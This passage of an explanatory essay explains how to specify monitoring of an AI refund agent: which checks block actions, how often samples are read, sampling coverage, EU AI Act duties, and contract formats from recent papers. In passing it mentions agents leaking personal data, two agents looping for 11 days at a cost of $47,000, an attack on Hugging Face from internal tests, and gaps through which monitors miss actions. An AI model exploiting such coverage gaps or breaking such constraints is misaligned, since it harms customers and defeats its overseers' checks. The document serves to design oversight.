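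Staff also had chances to notice. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with the old program. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees watched the positions grow on a screen that displayed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, the technology team made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too.

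The SEC's order also describes Knight's reviews, and doing them more often would probably not have helped. Before the rule took effect in 2011, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned, and later reviews also left this out. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. The reviews needed to be more thorough, because testing existing controls can't show which ones are missing.

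The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. Some brokers still neglect the yearly review. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, reports in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that some firms kept no record of which systems, controls and limits they had reviewed.

The most useful detail for the shop is that Knight had several controls at earlier stages, but no adequate one between its order router and the market. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. Suppose the shop's monitor checks the agent's proposed refund of $40, and a fault in the payment software then sends that refund 100 times. The monitor records one acceptable call, but $4,000 leaves the account. A check at the last step before the payment service would catch the repeats. An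 automatic comparison of payments sent with refunds approved would also catch them, provided it could stop further payments.

### Duties without a frequency in the EU

Most of the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. A refund agent probably isn't one, but an agent that assesses whether people are creditworthy would be. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, but it doesn't require anyone to read the records.

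That duty falls partly on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must monitor the system based on the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. The article sets loosely worded deadlines for these responses, but no interval for the checks that would reveal a problem. The provider's instructions could still set one. If they required people to read 500 sessions a week, a deployer that read none would struggle to show that it had followed them.

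Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An agent as busy as the shop's would handle about nine million sessions in that time. Six months is long enough to investigate a recent complaint, but a company that kept logs only for the minimum and reviewed its agent once a year would have deleted half the year's records by the time of the review.

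Article 26 is much more exact about police using AI to identify a suspect from recorded images or other biometric data in a targeted search. The police need authorisation from a judge or comparable authority beforehand, or within 48 hours at the latest, except for the first identification of a suspect from objective facts. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data linked to that use. They must also document every use and submit annual reports. These rules show that lawmakers can require full coverage, a deadline and a way to undo part of the harm when they have a specific action in mind.

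Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, have to monitor it after release. The European Union's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on its performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the technology and its risks. A provider could argue that either a monthly sample or a check of every action is systematic. The European Union's *Chapter IX* gives the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. That purpose seems hard to meet with a monthly sample when the harm is serious and irreversible.

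The European Commission may provide more detail. To give companies more flexibility, it originally proposed removing the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan, according to a summary on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments. The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still requires each provider to have a plan, and gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to adopt guidance with a template. The template might suggest frequencies, but the law doesn't require it to.

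The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 12 and 26. These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Providers of the listed uses may therefore have only three months between the Commission's guidance and when their duties begin.

The date Article 72 takes effect is less clear, because it belongs to a different chapter from the postponed duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reports that the article began to apply on August 2, 2026 to providers of AI in some regulated products. But under Article 72, providers must evaluate whether their systems comply with requirements that don't apply to those products until 2028, so it is hard to tell what these providers would have to measure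 before then.

### Default settings and claims of full coverage

If neither a standard nor a law provides a number, a shop may end up with the default setting of its monitoring software. Amazon's X-Ray, as mentioned earlier, records the first request of each second and 5% of any others. Its effect on the refund agent depends on what the software counts as a request. These are the shares it would record if requests arrived at random:

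| What counts as a request | Requests per second | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A session, at average traffic | 0.58 | 77% |
| A session, at five times average traffic | 2.9 | 36% |
| A tool call, at average traffic | 4.6 | 25% |

Such a default is reasonable for finding out why a website is slow. But it does not distinguish between looking up an order and refunding $900, so a privacy or refund check that relied on these records would miss many of the actions it was meant to examine.

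Sampling can also happen twice, once when the software stores traces and again when a monitor evaluates them. The two rates multiply:

true coverage = share of traces stored × share of stored traces evaluated

If the shop stores 10% of its traces and has a language model judge 10% of those, the model judges 1% of sessions, or 500 a day. That is enough to estimate the resolution rate. But if the privacy check examines every stored trace, a report might show 100% coverage even though the check covers only 10% of sessions. An employee who halves the storage rate to save money would also halve the privacy coverage, possibly without knowing it. The shop therefore needs separate settings for each requirement, and its blocking checks should receive every action directly, whatever the storage rate.

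It is equally important to check the denominator in AI developers' claims about their own monitoring. OpenAI monitors every outside customer's use of Astra with tools, but that doesn't mean it monitors all its agents, and the attack on Hugging Face came from internal tests. Anthropic's probe for weapons-related requests runs on all traffic, but it wouldn't detect an ordinary privacy leak. The classifier in Claude Code skips some low-risk actions, so it covers less than 100% of all actions, even if it examines every action that Anthropic considers risky.

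## How should a specification write it down?

The shop now has a different answer for each requirement, and it has to record those answers so that the people building the monitors can't misread them. Several formats for describing an agent's behaviour already exist.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts a method in which programmers state what must be true before, during and after a piece of code runs. A contract for an agent lists hard constraints, soft constraints and ways to recover. A single violation of a hard constraint, such as leaking personal data, breaks the contract. The agent may violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough. Because language models vary from run to run, the contract also states a probability of compliance, p. An agent satisfies the contract over a session if:

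P(every hard constraint holds at every step) ≥ p
P(whenever the soft score falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps) ≥ p

The soft score is the share of soft constraints that hold at a given step, and δ is the shortfall the contract tolerates. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical agents. At 0.99, 500 of the refund agent's 50,000 daily sessions could break a hard constraint. The shop would need a p of 0.9999 to limit this to five. The same p applies to soft constraints, so the shop would have to write separate contracts for privacy and politeness.

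Bhardwaj tested the method in 1,980 sessions. In the main test, seven models gave financial advice, each in 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without, and a language model judged 12 constraints after every turn. The average hard-constraint score was 0.973 with a contract and 0.961 without, and only two models improved significantly. The score is the share of constraints that held, so it can be high even when sessions fail the definition, which allows no hard violations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.946 with a contract but broke a hard constraint about twice per session.

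The judge found an average of 6.15 soft violations per session with a contract and 0.10 without one. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But the same judge examined both groups of sessions, so it should have found such violations in both. The agents may have behaved differently with a contract, or the measurements may have differed in some other way.

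Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a contract of numbered rules, each with test cases. An agent passes a case only if it succeeds in every one of three to five independent trials. It must pass 100% of the cases for safety rules and for abstention rules, which require it to decline to decide when evidence is missing. For quality rules, it must pass at least 95%. If the judge cannot reach a verdict, Song counts the case as a failure under safety and abstention rules, but under quality rules leaves it out of the pass rate and reports it separately.

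These percentages don't mean the same as the shop's. An agent that resolves 95% of attempts correctly would succeed in all five trials on only 77% of cases, if all cases were equally hard. A perfect safety result on 20 cases with five trials each rules out only failure rates above about 3% on those cases, and it rules out even less if trials of the same case tend to turn out alike.

Song reports two case studies and no controlled experiment. One case study tests a small program that doesn't use a language model, and the other illustrates the method with invented numbers.

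Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set limits on what an agent may consume, such as computing, money and time. They describe two agents that fell into a loop and ran for 11 days, leaving their owners with a $47,000 bill. None of these formats has a field for how often to check:

| Format | What the contract contains | How often checks run in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | Hard and soft constraints, probability of compliance | Every constraint at every step |
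| Song | Rules, required evidence, pass rates | Every session after release, plus a daily expert sample in one example |
| Ye and Tan | Budgets, time limits, conditions for success | Throughout the run |

Bhardwaj's checks take less than 10 milliseconds per action, but they only compare values that other programs must supply, such as whether a text contains personal data. Producing those values takes more computation than comparing them, and the contract doesn't specify how often to do it.

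Song keeps alert thresholds and tool names out of the contract so that engineers can change them without asking the business owner to approve a new version. That makes sense for tool names, but an engineer who halves coverage also changes how many violations the shop finds. The specification should therefore set the minimum coverage and the deadline, and leave the choice of software to the engineers.

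### The fields an entry needs

An entry for one requirement needs 11 fields:

1. **Requirement and unit.** The entry states what must hold, and whether to count calls, orders, replies or sessions.
2. **Action or rate.** For a rate, the entry also needs a period and a rule for judging the sample. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents, passes an agent only if the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the target. To prove a 95% success rate that way, the shop would need about 483 correct sessions out of 500. Its rule for daily lots would accept 467.
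3. **Coverage and selection.** "10% of stored traces" and "10% of sessions" can be very different samples.
4. **Deadline.** It must fall before the harm becomes irreversible.
5. **Blocking or after the fact.** The entry states whether the action waits for the verdict.
6. **Monitor errors.** The entry gives the tolerated miss and false-alarm rates, preferably as results on planted cases.
7. **Undecided verdicts.** A failed search for an approval is not proof that no approval exists. Xiao and colleagues separate what the agent must guarantee, such as staying within an authorised limit, from what it may assume, such as a policy service that supplies valid authorisations. The entry has to say what happens when that service is down.
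8. **Response to a violation.** Asking the agent to correct itself may not be enough. In Bhardwaj's longer sessions, two models always recovered after such a request, but Llama 3.3 recovered 50% of the time and Mistral Large 3 only 17%. The entry therefore needs a second step.
9. **Monitor failure.** A backup monitor helps little if it fails on the same cases. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents in which one handed work to the other. When at least one of two copies of the same model failed, both failed 90% of the time. A different model reduced the overlap. These agents did the work rather than checking it, but two monitors built on one model could share blind spots too.
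10. **Triggers for a change.** The entry lists the events that raise or lower the frequency, and those that require new tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit every reliability figure to the model version and mix of tasks that produced it.
11. **Owner and expiry date.** Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with a memory can change from one week to the next without any declared update. They recommend expiry conditions and a named owner where evidence is lacking. If nobody renews an entry, the checks should continue, but the shop should install no new version of the agent.

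### Entries for the refund agent

| Field | Refund limit | Privacy | Correct resolution | Reply time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and unit | Refunds total at most $500 per order unless a recorded approval covers them | No outgoing call contains a customer's personal data, except to that customer or as an approved list allows | At least 95% of sessions end as the returns policy requires | At least 95% of replies go out within 20 seconds |
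| Action or rate | Action | Action | Rate, judged on the last two samples | Rate, calculated daily |
| Coverage and selection | All payments, vouchers and credits | All calls that can send text outside; people also read 400 random sessions a day with messages to outside firms | Random 1% of sessions, about 500 a day, picked at noon and midnight | All replies, including any that never go out |
| Deadline | Before payment; verdict within 0.3 seconds | Before sending; verdict within 0.3 seconds for customers, 10 minutes for firms | 48 hours after a fall to 90%; 10 days after a fall to 94% | One hour, if under 90% of the past hour's replies were on time |
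| Blocking? | Yes | Yes, except the sample | No | No |
| Monitor errors | No misses in 300 planted violations; at most 0.01% false alarms | At most 8 misses in 300 planted leaks; at most 0.05% false alarms | Readers miss at most 10% of failures and wrongly fail at most 0.5% of correct sessions | Times accurate to 0.1 seconds |
| Undecided verdicts | Hold the payment | Hold the text | Report separately; investigate if above 2% | Count as late |
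| Response to a violation | Block and explain; after three blocks, pass the session to an employee | Block and have an employee review it; if the text has left, tell the privacy officer at once | Reopen the case; restore the previous version if over 8% are wrong or the cumulative sum passes 20 | Add computing capacity or pass waiting customers to employees |
| Monitor failure | Make no payments; test daily with a fake refund | Send only a fixed notice; test daily with planted leaks | Install no new version until employees have read the missing sample | Use the message server's records |
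| Triggers for a change | Coverage stays at 100%; repeat the planted tests before any new model, prompt, tool or payment route | As for refunds; after a leak, people read all messages to that recipient for a week | Read 1,500 more sessions a day when the sum passes 10; read every session in a new version's trial | Coverage stays at 100%; repeat the timing test after software changes |
| Owner and expiry | Finance manager, 12 months | Privacy officer, 6 months | Head of customer service, 6 months | Operations manager, 12 months |

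The refund limit and privacy need full coverage because a single violation does harm that the shop can rarely undo. For the refund limit, no misses in 300 planted violations would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate on such cases is below 1%.

For privacy, eight misses in 300 is the most that still shows a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence. The false-alarm limit depends on the staff available. If the agent makes 150,000 outgoing calls a day, a rate of 0.05% produces 75 false alarms, which take one employee a little over six hours to review.

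The shop checks only a sample of sessions for correct resolution because reading all 50,000 at three minutes each would take 2,500 hours a day. It samples twice a day so that it can usually act within 48 hours of a fault starting, without extra reading. If it took one midnight-to-midnight sample instead, a fault that started at noon would affect only half of that day's sample, and the shop might not restore the old version until the evening two days later, about 54 hours after the fault began.

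The shop measures every reply time because the trace already contains it. The one-hour alarm doesn't reflect serious harm. It just costs very little.

Some values in the table are choices rather than results. Nothing in the shop's data shows that an entry should expire after six months rather than eight, or that an employee should take over after three blocks rather than four.

### Rewriting a vague clause

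Suppose the shop's contract with a software supplier says: "Safety is monitored continuously, and quality is sampled." One engineer might block every bad payment before it takes effect. Another might search the stored traces every night, although the shop stores only 10% of them. For quality, one might choose sessions at random and the other might read those with complaints. All four checks fit the clause. A more useful version would be:

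> A monitor checks every payment, voucher and credit, and every tool call that can send text outside the company, before it takes effect. The monitor holds the action if it finds a violation, cannot decide, or does not answer within the time stated in the entry. Only an authorised employee may release a held action. At noon and midnight, a program selects 1% of all sessions that ended in the previous 12 hours, including those in which the agent never replied, with every session having an equal chance of selection. Employees compare each selected session with the returns policy that applied at the time and mark it correct, wrong or undecided. They finish the midnight sample by 1 p.m. and the noon sample by 5 p.m. If more than 8% of the decided sessions in the last two samples are wrong, the head of customer service restores the previous version within one hour.

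Two engineers could use different software for this, but they would check the same actions at the same moments. They might still disagree about what counts as personal data. Song's method deals with this by attaching four kinds of concrete situation to each rule. For privacy, an ordinary case might be a parcel firm that receives an address for a collection. A borderline case might be the message about a customer's surgery. In a failure case, the list of approved recipients is unavailable, and in a hostile case, a customer asks for someone else's file.

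The shop can test the wording of its rule before anyone builds the monitor. Song has at least two experts label the same cases independently and treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the rule is probably ambiguous. If the two engineers label 50 sample messages and disagree about six, the shop should settle how to label those six and add them to the rule as examples.

The finished specification is for engineers, and the shop shouldn't simply copy it into the agent's prompt. When Bhardwaj put contract rules into the models' instructions, words such as "prohibited" triggered the cloud provider's content filter, which blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and use a less restrictive filter.

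### False precision and convenient labels

A sceptical manager could object that the table makes guesses look like measurements. The $5,000 of harm per leak and the 5,000 extra failures that staff can correct are both estimates. Precise figures can mislead. Bhardwaj combines compliance, stability and recovery into one reliability score, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 0.949 with the full contract. When Bhardwaj removed the soft constraints, the score rose to 0.975 because there was less for the agent to violate. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that if a reliability estimate relies on a wrong assumption about how failures are related, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

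These are good reasons to avoid combined scores and to mark each number as measured, estimated or chosen, but not to replace the numbers with words like "frequently". If the shop writes "500 sessions a day" and later finds that it needs 800, it can correct the number, but nobody can tell whether it has kept a promise to check frequently. Many of the numbers, such as the interval between audits, don't have to be exact. For the rarest and most severe harms, the entry should require full coverage or remove the agent's access, without giving a probability.

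The second objection is that a team that pays for its own monitoring has an incentive to call a behaviour "performance" and sample it to save money. The entries make this harder because they have no field for that label. A team that wanted to sample privacy would have to rewrite the requirement as a rate, such as "at least 99.9% of sessions contain no leak". If the shop requires every rate to come with the number of violations it permits, the entry must also include "up to 50 leaks a day", which the privacy officer is unlikely to sign.

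This works only if the person who approves the entry doesn't benefit from the saving. In Song's method, the business owner approves the intended behaviour, and whether a contract takes effect depends on a review, not on its author. Song also forbids any program that improves an agent from changing the criteria used to score that agent. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes policies that their owner defines and signs cryptographically, with a record of versions. The shop could use such a record to see who reduced a check and when.

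None of this will stop a company whose managers have decided to accept the leaks, although a signed entry would make that decision hard to deny later. Teams can also be too strict and demand a blocking check for every behaviour, because nobody wants to be responsible for having only sampled one that went wrong. The false-alarm field limits this, since the alarms from each new blocking check have to fit within the hours employees have to review them.
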